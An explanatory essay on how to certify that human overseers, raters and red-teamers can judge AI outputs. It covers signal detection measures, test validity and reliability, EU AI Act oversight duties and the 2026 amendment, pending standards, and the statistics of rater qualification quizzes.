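# Certifying that human overseers and raters can judge AI outputs

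## What a certificate for overseers would have to show

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on people to catch the systems' mistakes. Some of these people work mainly before release, scoring a model's answers or looking for its failures. Others oversee running systems whose outputs affect patients, customers or job applicants. The EU's AI Act requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems but prescribes no test of that competence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. It also warns that oversight fails easily, as when people miss wrong outputs or sometimes make correct ones wrong.

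One of the three jobs that matter here is the rater's, which is to score or compare AI outputs. For example, a rater might read two chatbot answers to a question about mixing painkillers and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer, so if she mistakes confident nonsense for a good answer, the next model may produce more of it.

A red-teamer searches a model for failures. For example, he might try to talk a shop's customer-service bot into revealing another customer's address. Managers use his findings to decide what to repair and whether to release the bot. If he finds nothing, either the bot is safe or he is bad at searching, and his report looks the same in both cases.

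An overseer reviews an AI system's outputs while it is in use and can reject or stop them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who checks a head scan after an AI tool has highlighted possible bleeding. If the tool misses a bleed and she agrees with it, the bleed goes untreated. If she accepts a false alarm, a healthy person may undergo an unnecessary procedure.

Anyone who issued a certificate for one of these jobs would be vouching only that the person catches enough errors, without rejecting too much good work, when judging a specific kind of output with specific tools and a specific amount of time. These conditions matter because a lawyer who spots invented cases in a legal brief may miss a wrong dose in a discharge letter, and may miss the invented cases too if she has forty seconds for each page.

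The usual credentials do not show that an overseer can judge AI outputs. A certificate of attendance proves only that someone sat through a course. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe a long dispute in the older professions over whether graduating from an accredited programme is enough to prove competence. Schools tend to hold that it is. Their critics answer that schools need tuition income and have reasons to keep weak students, so someone independent should do the testing. In the mid-1800s authorities relaxed some licensing rules, partly because they trusted the schools of medicine and law. More schools opened to meet the demand, and by the end of the century that trust had faded. Newer badges and microcredentials are no more reliable, since Margolis and colleagues find little agreement on quality standards for them.

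A professional title is better evidence, but it shows knowledge of a field rather than skill at judging AI outputs. A radiologist's licence rests on medical exams, which don't establish that she reads a scan equally well after a program has drawn a box around the suspicious part. General AI literacy, a broad understanding of how AI systems work and fail, doesn't establish this skill either. Many people know that chatbots invent references but still cannot pick out the invented one.

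Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, make the same distinction for regulators. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that an overseer has had training, has heard that people tend to over-trust machines, and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have the overseer use the system for a set period and count how many bad outputs she catches. The checklist is cheap but may lead to certifying oversight that does not work. The experiment needs specialists, may not carry over to another workplace, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. These are serious drawbacks, but only the experiment produces evidence for the claim above.

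### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

The share of correct decisions is a badly misleading score for such an experiment. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory instead, a framework that statisticians and psychologists developed in the 1950s for decisions on noisy evidence. They treat errors as the signal that an overseer has to detect. The theory separates how well she detects errors from how readily she reports one, given the evidence she sees.

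Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. The share of outputs that are wrong is the prevalence, here 2%. An overseer catches 16 of the 20, which gives her a hit rate of 80%. She also flags 98 of the 980 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. So d′ = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

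In the model behind the formula, every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. d′ is the distance between their peaks. An overseer who cannot tell wrong from right flags both kinds at the same rate, so her d′ is zero however many outputs she flags.

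An overseer with a d′ of 2.1 is clearly useful, but she can still score lower on accuracy than someone who approves everything. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad, she flags 114, and only 16 of those flags (14%) are right. She also passes 882 good outputs, so her accuracy is 89.8%, while a colleague who approves all 1,000 without reading them scores 98%.

The overseer also has to choose how much suspicion is enough to flag. Researchers measure this willingness to flag with the criterion, c, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate as −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A negative c means that a person flags on thin evidence, and a positive c that she wants more; the overseer in the example has a c of 0.22. Here is how she compares with two colleagues of the same sensitivity and with the one who never looks:

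| Overseer | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 19 | 310 | 6% | 68.9% | 2.1 |
| Example above | 16 | 98 | 14% | 89.8% | 2.1 |
| Flags reluctantly | 10 | 17 | 37% | 97.3% | 2.1 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | no flags | 98.0% | none shown |

If these four people were ranked by accuracy, the one who never checks the outputs would come first and the one who catches nearly every error would come last, so accuracy alone cannot certify an overseer. Neither can d′ alone, since three of them have the same d′ and one of those three misses half the errors. An issuer needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each error caught, which may be a great many when the error concerns a brain bleed.

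Low prevalence causes most of this problem, but some of it remains even when both kinds of item are equally common. Wixted's 2026 article on the theory for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people in a memory test where half the items are of each kind. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the other 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, although both have a d′ of 2.0. Wixted also points out that a test must contain items of both kinds, a rule that researchers still break surprisingly often. If examiners showed an overseer only wrong outputs, she could get full marks by flagging everything.

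Prevalence also changes how often a flag is right. If half of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the overseer in the example, with the same two rates, would catch 400 errors and wrongly flag 50 good outputs, so 89% of her flags would be right instead of 14%. An examiner who builds a half-and-half test therefore has to recalculate this percentage for the prevalence in her actual work before making any claim about her flags. Even then, the examiner is assuming that her two rates stay the same when errors become rare.

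Some of this does not apply to raters who pick the better of two answers. They choose the answer that seems stronger, so they have no threshold to set, and Wixted accepts percent correct as a fair measure of such choices. Raters who pass or fail single answers are in the same position as overseers.

An experiment supports including the phrase "with these tools" in the certificate's claim. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, with a threshold (c) 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help. Participants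 who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to where they set the threshold. These were lay people detecting themes in puzzles, not professionals detecting AI errors, so the numbers will not transfer. But a change of interface can probably also alter the mix of an overseer's mistakes without changing her accuracy, and an examiner who tested her only on the old interface would not detect this.

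### Validity, reliability and the pass mark

Hit rates and d′ describe how someone did on one set of outputs. A certificate requires more evidence, and exam developers have a vocabulary for it. Their reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), produced jointly by three American associations, for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME).

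AERA, APA and NCME define validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular reading of test scores for a particular use. They call it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test", because the same test can serve one purpose well and another badly. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Similarly, evidence that a quiz identifies good raters of casual chat does not show that it identifies good overseers in a hospital. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the skill, for example by including only factual errors and no omissions. Its scores can also reflect things unrelated to the skill, such as familiarity with the testing software.

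Michael Kane, a specialist in validity, made this into a working method. The examiner writes down every step of reasoning from a candidate's answers to the decision about her, then tests the weakest step. Kane, Clauser and Kane apply the method to professional exams in a chapter of Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's *Testing in the Professions* (2017) and identify four inferences. For an overseer, scoring would turn her flags into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Generalisation would extend that result to other outputs of the same kind on another day. Extrapolation would extend it from the test to her daily work, where outputs queue up and no examiner is present. The decision would be to grant or refuse the certificate by comparing her result with the pass mark. If evidence refutes any one of these inferences, the whole argument fails.

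An overseers' exam looks weakest on extrapolation, the step from test results to performance in practice. Kane and his co-authors concede that some doubt about this step always remains. They describe the argument as one-sided because a candidate who cannot handle simplified test problems will very likely struggle with real ones, but a candidate who can handle them may still struggle. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail, which is a problem for an employer who wants the certificate as an assurance about the people who passed.

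*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the extent to which scores stay the same across occasions, editions of the test, and the raters who mark the answers. When people do the scoring, examiners also look at inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different people score the same outputs, usually with a correction for agreement by chance. The overseer in the example caught 16 of 20 errors. With so few errors, luck strongly affects her score, and a 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If she caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%. But if only 2% of outputs contain errors, she would have to review 10,000 outputs to encounter 200 errors. Examiners can therefore hardly avoid giving the test a much higher error rate than the job has, which makes it harder to defend extrapolating from her test score to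 her performance on the job.

Standard setting is the procedure for deciding which score is good enough. NCME's *Standard Setting I* (2025) describes the result, the passing or cut score, as the lowest score at which examiners will deem a person competent. ANSI, the American standards institute, observes that training organisations like round pass marks and that 70% is a popular choice. On the 1,000 outputs above, a pass mark of 70% correct would pass the overseer who approves everything and fail the one who catches 19 errors out of 20. A sensible standard for overseers would set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. Somebody would have to defend both figures, as medical licensing bodies defend the pass marks for their exams, using formal panels of judges.

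### The answer key

All of these calculations assume an answer key, a record of which 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. Without one, an examiner cannot tell whether a flag is a hit or a false alarm. The examiner can still count how often a person flags outputs and how often she agrees with her colleagues, but people who share a blind spot will agree with each other when they all miss the same error.

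There are two common ways to get an answer key. Experts can decide the correct judgement on some outputs in advance and mix these known-answer questions, also called gold questions, into the test. Or the examiner can insert mistakes, called planted errors, into good outputs. With planted errors, the examiner is more certain where the mistakes are, but they may not resemble the ones the system makes by itself.

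Reliability statistics will not reveal the harm done by a faulty answer key. AERA, APA and NCME use this case to distinguish validity from reliability, because an incorrect key is a systematic error that reduces validity but does not affect reliability. Suppose the experts who set the key overlooked a subtle mistake. This would hurt the best overseers most, because a candidate who catches the mistake is marked as raising a false alarm at every retest, while candidates who miss it look better than they are.

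Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend their account to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and the answer key for unfair outputs depends on which standard of fairness the examiner picks. The available definitions cannot all be satisfied at once, so an overseer might pass under one and fail under another with the same flags. For other outputs, such as long technical work that experts cannot check with confidence, perhaps nobody can write the key. A red-teamer's key would be a complete list of the model's flaws, and a developer who had that list would have little need for the red-teamer. An examiner who wants to measure a red-teamer's hit rate therefore has to plant some flaws in the model first.

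## The EU AI Act: a duty of competence without a test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some systems as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and supporting medical diagnosis. The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program is a deployer, and its loan officers will probably be the overseers.

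Article 14 binds providers. Under its text, which Langer and colleagues reprint, they must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers should be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
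- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The provider must deliver the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do all this, as appropriate and proportionate. It can plausibly meet this duty with a clear screen, a good manual and a working stop button, without anyone showing that a particular loan officer notices a bad credit score. The item on automation bias requires even less, because it covers only awareness, and a person can know that she trusts the machine too much and still do so. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for reducing this bias asymmetric. Providers have to make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how much time a loan officer has for each file.

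Article 26(2) requires deployers to designate people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, as summarised in VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). Deployers can easily document training and authority, but competence is harder to document because the Act doesn't define it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) noticed the same gap in drafts of the law, which did not specify the qualifications or certificates that overseers need. He allowed that a law covering every sector perhaps couldn't say more. That seems fair, since a radiologist's job has little in common with a loan officer's, but it leaves the problem to whoever writes the detailed rules.

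Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, though a wrong match probably does the most damage in those settings.

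Laux objected that the draft gave no reason why two people are better than one. He argued that if the aim was better judgement, the law should add a third person, because two are too few to pool their opinions. His objection applies to a panel that votes, but here both checkers must agree before anyone acts, which reduces wrongful identifications. If each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. In practice, a false match that fools one checker often involves a similar face, so it will tend to fool the other too, and the real figure will fall between 4% and 20%. The rule also blocks some true matches. If each checker independently rejects 10% of them, the pair blocks 19%.

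All of this depends on the second person checking independently. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that the two would share responsibility in a way that left neither fully responsible.

### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment rewrote Article 4, which concerns the AI literacy of staff in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual.

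The legislators say in the regulation's preamble that they made the change because companies had told them a strict duty would not suit every kind of business, and data suggested it placed an extra burden on firms, particularly smaller ones. The Commission will publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives will recommend common objectives.

Article 26(2) still imposes a competence requirement, separate from the softer duty in Article 4. Article 4 covers anyone who works with any AI system on a company's behalf, including someone in marketing who drafts slogans with a chatbot, and a company complies by making an effort. Article 26(2) covers only the overseers of high-risk systems, and it requires the deployer to choose people who have the competence. On a plain reading, a bank that put an unqualified clerk in charge of its credit-scoring system could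 not defend itself by pointing to Article 4. It might still escape liability, because nobody has said how much competence is enough.

The amendment does not change the text of Articles 14 and 26. It allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for certain regulated products where other EU law already protects people at least as well, but this power does not extend to Article 26. It also adds Article 26 to the list of subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines are the obvious place to say what evidence of competence a deployer should hold.

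There is time to write them, since the amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, deployers do not have to satisfy Article 26(2).

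### The missing standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that the law leaves out. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the legislators cited the delay as a reason for the postponement. By October 2026 the bodies had produced one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the others.

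Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, still cited this combined version when it issued an oversight guideline to help companies until the standards arrive. The standards bodies have since split the document into three, and oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft for comment on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the closing date.

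The draft's table of contents, which DIN makes available, is more promising than the Act. It has headings for overloaded overseers, for reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and for cases where no human could intervene in time. One clause is titled "Testing for automation bias", but it is unclear from the title who would be tested. A provider might test its screen on sample users during development, which would reveal little about the loan officers at a particular bank. Or a deployer might test its own staff. The first seems more likely, because BSI's entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The only heading about reviewers' competence comes under biometric identification.

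VDE expected the standard to cover the information that providers put in their instructions for use, including competency requirements for the deployer's overseers. If the final version keeps this, the company selling a system will state who is fit to check it. The provider knows the system's failures best, but it also has a commercial reason to set requirements that the customer's current staff already meet.

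ISO and IEC are preparing a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, outside the EU's own programme. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft reached the voting stage on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The document is meant to guide organisations of every type. It can help a deployer organise oversight, but following it would not bring the legal presumption, which only harmonised standards confer.

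Europe already has a competence standard for one AI occupation. The list of published standards on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes EN 18274, on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The list includes no equivalent standard for overseers.

Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the oversight draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. If these documents end up defining a competent overseer, the people whose loans and job applications overseers check have an interest in seeing the definition.

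### Compliance by checklist or by experiment

Until the standards settle the matter, a regulator could check compliance with Article 14 using either method that Langer and colleagues describe, an auditor's checklist or an experiment on real overseers. This table compares the two methods for each ability. The middle column builds on the sample checklist from Langer and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives measurements that an experimenter could plausibly take.

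| Ability in Article 14(4) | What an auditor could tick | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | The overseer attended training on them | Whether she can predict which cases the system gets wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Somebody told her about it | How much a wrong recommendation shifts her own decision |
| Interpret outputs | The manual explains the scores | Whether she reads a score of 0.7 as the developers meant it |
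| Override | She has permission and a button | How many wrong and how many correct outputs she reverses |
| Stop the system | A stop button exists | How long she takes to halt it after a staged fault |

A checklist suits small firms, but Langer and colleagues see no natural limit to what it could include. An auditor could keep adding items about the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts or the design of her screen, at any level of detail. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement might also pass, because a company can set up whatever oversight is convenient and then argue that it was the best possible.

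In the experiment, researchers would count the bad outputs that overseers catch and record whether overseers intervene when necessary and override accurately. An overseer who notices an error may still let it through because the queue is long, or she may override it and introduce another mistake.

For a hiring tool that recommends whom to interview, the test might begin with experienced recruiters agreeing on the right decision for several hundred past applications, to serve as an answer key. The experimenter then picks a mix of correct and wrong recommendations, planting errors if the tool has made too few of its own, as is routine in checks on baggage screeners. The company's actual overseers work through the files on their usual screen and at their usual speed, and the experimenter records every flag, what the overseer did next and whether her final decision was right.

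Measuring automation bias requires a comparison group that judges the same applications without the tool. If 30% of that group reject a good applicant, and 50% of people using the tool do so when it recommends rejection, then the tool raised the rate of wrongful rejection by an estimated 20 percentage points. Asking overseers whether they are aware of automation bias would not reveal this effect.

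A regulator needs a larger test to judge individual overseers than to judge the company. If ten overseers each face 20 wrong recommendations, the test has 200 in total. If the ten are roughly alike, that is enough to estimate the team's average hit rate to within five or six percentage points either way. But 20 per person is far too few to tell which of the ten should not be doing the job. So a company could have decent evidence that its oversight works as a whole and still be unable to certify anybody on the team.

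Langer and colleagues consider the effort involved a drawback of experiments. Experiments require specialists and have to be repeated, and a sound conclusion about, say, which kind of explanation helps overseers may take several studies and a statistical synthesis of their results. Jobs also differ too much for a common test. Someone watching an autonomous vehicle has to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone checking hiring decisions may need training in ethics.

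As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. But even a department that approves everything unread could clearly pass the checklist, because it can still have full training records, signed statements about automation bias and a stop button on every desk. It would make more sense to choose where to run experiments by how much harm a missed error could do, and to pick some companies at random so that good paperwork doesn't exempt them from testing.

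### Who is qualified, and what counts as effective

An experimenter also needs to know what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three ways of doing this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

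Handover is harder than it sounds because it often depends on the system to pass unusual cases to a person. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection briefing on automated decisions, lists the belief that systems do this reliably among the flawed assumptions about human oversight.

An overseer can detect most errors and still fail to achieve synergy. The overseer described earlier catches 16 of 20 wrong outputs but also flags 98 of 980 correct ones. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and each flag reverses one, she corrects 16 errors and creates 98, so the 1,000 decisions now contain 102 errors instead of 20. To reduce the total while still catching 16 errors, she would have to reverse fewer than 16 correct decisions, a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. If a flag instead sends the file to a colleague for a careful second look, the same overseer is very useful. A certificate would therefore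 need to state what happens after an overseer raises a flag.

Gaube and colleagues treat the overseer's ability as one of several conditions for catching an error, and they don't name a degree or a score that would qualify her. Warning signs must reach her in time, and she must notice them and read them correctly. To act on them, she needs the authority and skill to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to take the risk. Intervention must also be possible in the circumstances. A test of the overseer covers perhaps half of these conditions. An excellent overseer will still miss errors if the warning signs are in a log she can't open, or if her employer rewards her for approving outputs quickly.

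They also distinguish several kinds of overseer. A radiologist who corrects a single report needs medical judgement, a developer who watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy needs statistics, and a compliance officer needs to know the rules. "Competence" in Article 26(2) can't mean the same thing for all of them. Overseers also need practice to stay competent. People who rely on an AI system get less practice at the underlying task, so they may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, which is an argument for certificates that expire.

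Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which an organisation records these conditions. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it exposed unclear roles and overlooked risks. The template is better than most checklists, but it is still closer to a checklist than to an experiment. The exercise showed that people can complete it and learn from doing so, but did not measure whether their overseers then caught more errors.

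### Whether oversight rules do harm

European regulators addressed token oversight before the AI Act existed. EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions without their consent, and a company might try to get round it by having an employee click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the national data-protection authorities, ruled this out in 2017 guidance, which Laux quotes. Under the guidance, human review must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

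This test has more force than Article 26(2), because a company whose reviewers merely rubber-stamp decisions can fail to show that a human took part at all. But it also leaves competence undefined, and a regulator investigating afterwards has to infer it from records. The obvious record to check is how often reviewers overturn the machine's decisions. If they never do so over thousands of decisions by a system with known errors, something is wrong. A plausible reversal rate is much weaker evidence that reviewers are competent. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who reverses 20 decisions in 1,000 may have corrected every error, or may have reversed 20 correct decisions and missed all the errors.

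In a 2022 survey of policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. He concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They rely on algorithms too much in some situations and too little in others, and they are bad at judging whether a prediction is accurate. In his view, the rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who signs each decision, and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry, warning of an illusion of control and of overseers who become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

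Laux, drawing on Green, notes that organisations usually introduce an AI system when it outperforms people at a task. They then ask people to correct it at that same task. A person who is worse on average may still recognise particular mistakes, such as when the system reads a smudge on a scan as a tumour, but an employer cannot assume that the overseer will be useful.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice in a written report and support its proposed form of oversight with evidence. If none existed, the evidence would have to come from experiments that test people and the algorithm together. An agency that could not show that its overseers catch errors could not cite oversight as a safeguard.

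Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but doesn't reject oversight. He thinks the evidence on human bias is too mixed for a general verdict, so each system needs its own tests. His proposal borrows from democracies, which earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and the separation of powers. From this he derives six principles for AI: organisations should justify their use of a system and its oversight, rotate auditors, make some decisions collectively, limit the power of any one oversight body, let people appeal, and publish how oversight works. He distinguishes people who shape a decision as it is made, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, from those who review it later, such as an auditor. Rotation is for the reviewers, who may go easy on a company that could hire them again.

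This only partly answers Green, because an honest overseer with plenty of time may still fail to see that a credit score is wrong. Laux expects all the principles to improve overseers' incentives, but is uncertain how several of them would affect competence. Rotation could even reduce competence, because auditors would have less chance to learn how a system fails. Appeals can correct some errors, but only if the people harmed find out and complain.

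Laux's position on competence is close to Green's. He wants organisations, especially in the public sector, to test overseers and publish the results, but he cautions that tests are easier to design for preventing injuries than for protecting rights, where people disagree about what a good outcome is. He thought reading such a testing requirement into the draft Act would go too far, and suggested that the technical standards should make it mandatory to disclose overseers' performance. In the contents of prEN 18229-3, the documentation chapter has headings for instructions for use and technical documentation, but none for overseers' performance.

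## Qualification quizzes for raters

The AI Act does not require anyone to test overseers, but AI developers have tested raters for years. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers and chose them based on their performance on a screening test. Employers now commonly give raters a short quiz of questions with known answers, then hide more of these questions in the ordinary work of those who pass. If a rater gets too many wrong, the employer drops the rater or discards their work.

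Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) used one such quiz in *SafeTutors*, a study of whether AI tutors harm learning, for example by giving the answer as soon as a student complains that a problem is hard. They automatically generated thousands of student questions, each meant to lead a tutor into a particular kind of mistake, and needed people to check that the questions did so. Candidates came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and had to hold a degree in science, engineering or mathematics. In the quiz, they read ten exchanges between a student and a tutor, each labelled with a type of risk, and confirmed or rejected each label. The pass mark was eight, and 24 of 33 candidates passed. Candidates also had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of a 15-item practice round. Apparently nobody failed that round, since 24 workers went on to the main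 task.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta screened raters who judged whether chatbot answers in 47 language varieties read like a native speaker's. Raters from an outside vendor first took a quiz that mixed questions about the guidelines with sample ratings. They then took practice tests on each of the four qualities they would score, such as fluency and local factual accuracy. Meta's researchers had decided the correct ratings for these tests beforehand. Raters who scored below 80% went back for retraining. Once the work began, Meta compared the vendor's ratings with those of its own expert raters to find systematic mistakes.

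Most publications disclose less than this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent conference papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. Only 22% mentioned any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, and 6% mentioned filtering out bad data, for instance with attention checks. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. Reporting has improved since 2018, but papers still often omit how the raters were trained and how far they agreed, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. Some of these teams may well have screened their raters without saying so. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Meta, describes commercial practice as relying on an honour code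 or on laborious checks by experts.

### How much ten questions can show

Consider a rater who judges 70% of items correctly and takes a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of eight. She is below the 80% standard, so she ought to fail. If the questions are a random sample of the work and her answers are independent, the chance that she gets exactly k of them right is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10−k)

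where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of ten. This comes to 23% for eight right answers, 12% for nine and 3% for ten, so she passes 38% of the time. The same calculation for other raters and other quizzes gives these chances of passing:

| True accuracy | 10 questions, one attempt | 10 questions, up to three attempts | 100 questions, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 42% | almost 0% |
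| 70% | 38% | 76% | 2% |
| 80% | 68% | 97% | 56% |
| 90% | 93% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The column for three attempts assumes new questions each time and no learning in between. Retraining like Meta's should make some raters better, but a 70% rater who learned nothing from it would still have about a three-in-four chance of passing within three attempts.

An employer sees only who passed. If 100 people apply, 25 at each of the four levels, about 54 pass the short quiz at the first attempt, and 14 of those are below the standard. About 39 pass the 100-question quiz, and almost all of them meet the standard. However, 11 of the 25 people who are exactly 80% accurate fail the long quiz.

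Exam developers measure this kind of luck with the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between someone's score and the score they would average over many equivalent quizzes. For a person with true accuracy p who answers n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n). At 80% accuracy, it is about 13 percentage points on ten questions and 4 points on 100, so a rater who is 80% accurate can easily score 70% on a ten-question quiz by chance.

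The same luck lowers the reliability of the quiz, which exam developers express as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Among the 100 applicants, true accuracy has a variance of 125 (in squared percentage points), and chance adds another 175 on a ten-question quiz. Reliability is therefore 125/300, or 0.42. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens if the examiner makes a quiz k times as long with questions of the same kind:

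new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability. Ten times as many questions would raise it from 0.42 to 0.88, and 56 questions would be enough for 0.80. These figures depend on who applies. If all the candidates were about equally good, the same ten questions would have a much lower reliability, because there would be few real differences for them to pick up.

An employer who only needs to decide whom to hire may care more about decision consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same verdict on two equivalent quizzes. For these applicants, it is 67% with ten questions and 87% with 100, compared with 50% if each verdict were a coin toss. But for people at exactly 80%, consistency falls from 56% to 51%, because a longer quiz brings their chance of passing closer to one half. Wherever the pass mark is set, adding questions won't make the verdicts consistent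 for people exactly on it.

We can infer little about the accuracy of the workers who passed from the SafeTutors pass rate of 73%. About 73% would have passed if every candidate had been 82% accurate, or if three-quarters had been 90% accurate and the rest 60%. In the second case, a longer quiz would have been well worth the money.

A single total score also hides which mistakes a rater makes, as accuracy does for overseers. Hazra and colleagues gave another group, undergraduates who checked the science, a quiz with five sound questions and five flawed ones. A candidate who accepted all the sound questions but caught only three of the flawed ones would score 8 out of 10 and pass, with a hit rate of 60%. So would a candidate who caught every flaw but rejected two sound questions, though the two would do quite different damage. In the crowd workers' main task, the final label confirmed the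 assigned risk in about 85% of cases. If the practice round had the same mix, a worker who confirmed everything without reading it would have passed the 80% threshold.

### Hidden questions during the work

Hidden known-answer questions can make up for a short quiz because they accumulate. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used known-answer questions for 5–10% of each batch. At the higher rate, a rater who answers 1,000 questions has answered 100 hidden ones, which gives the employer the results of a long quiz without a separate exam. The researchers, however, judged each batch separately and rejected any that failed its checks. If a batch contained two checks and one miss was enough to fail, a rater with 90% accuracy would have 19% of her batches rejected by chance.

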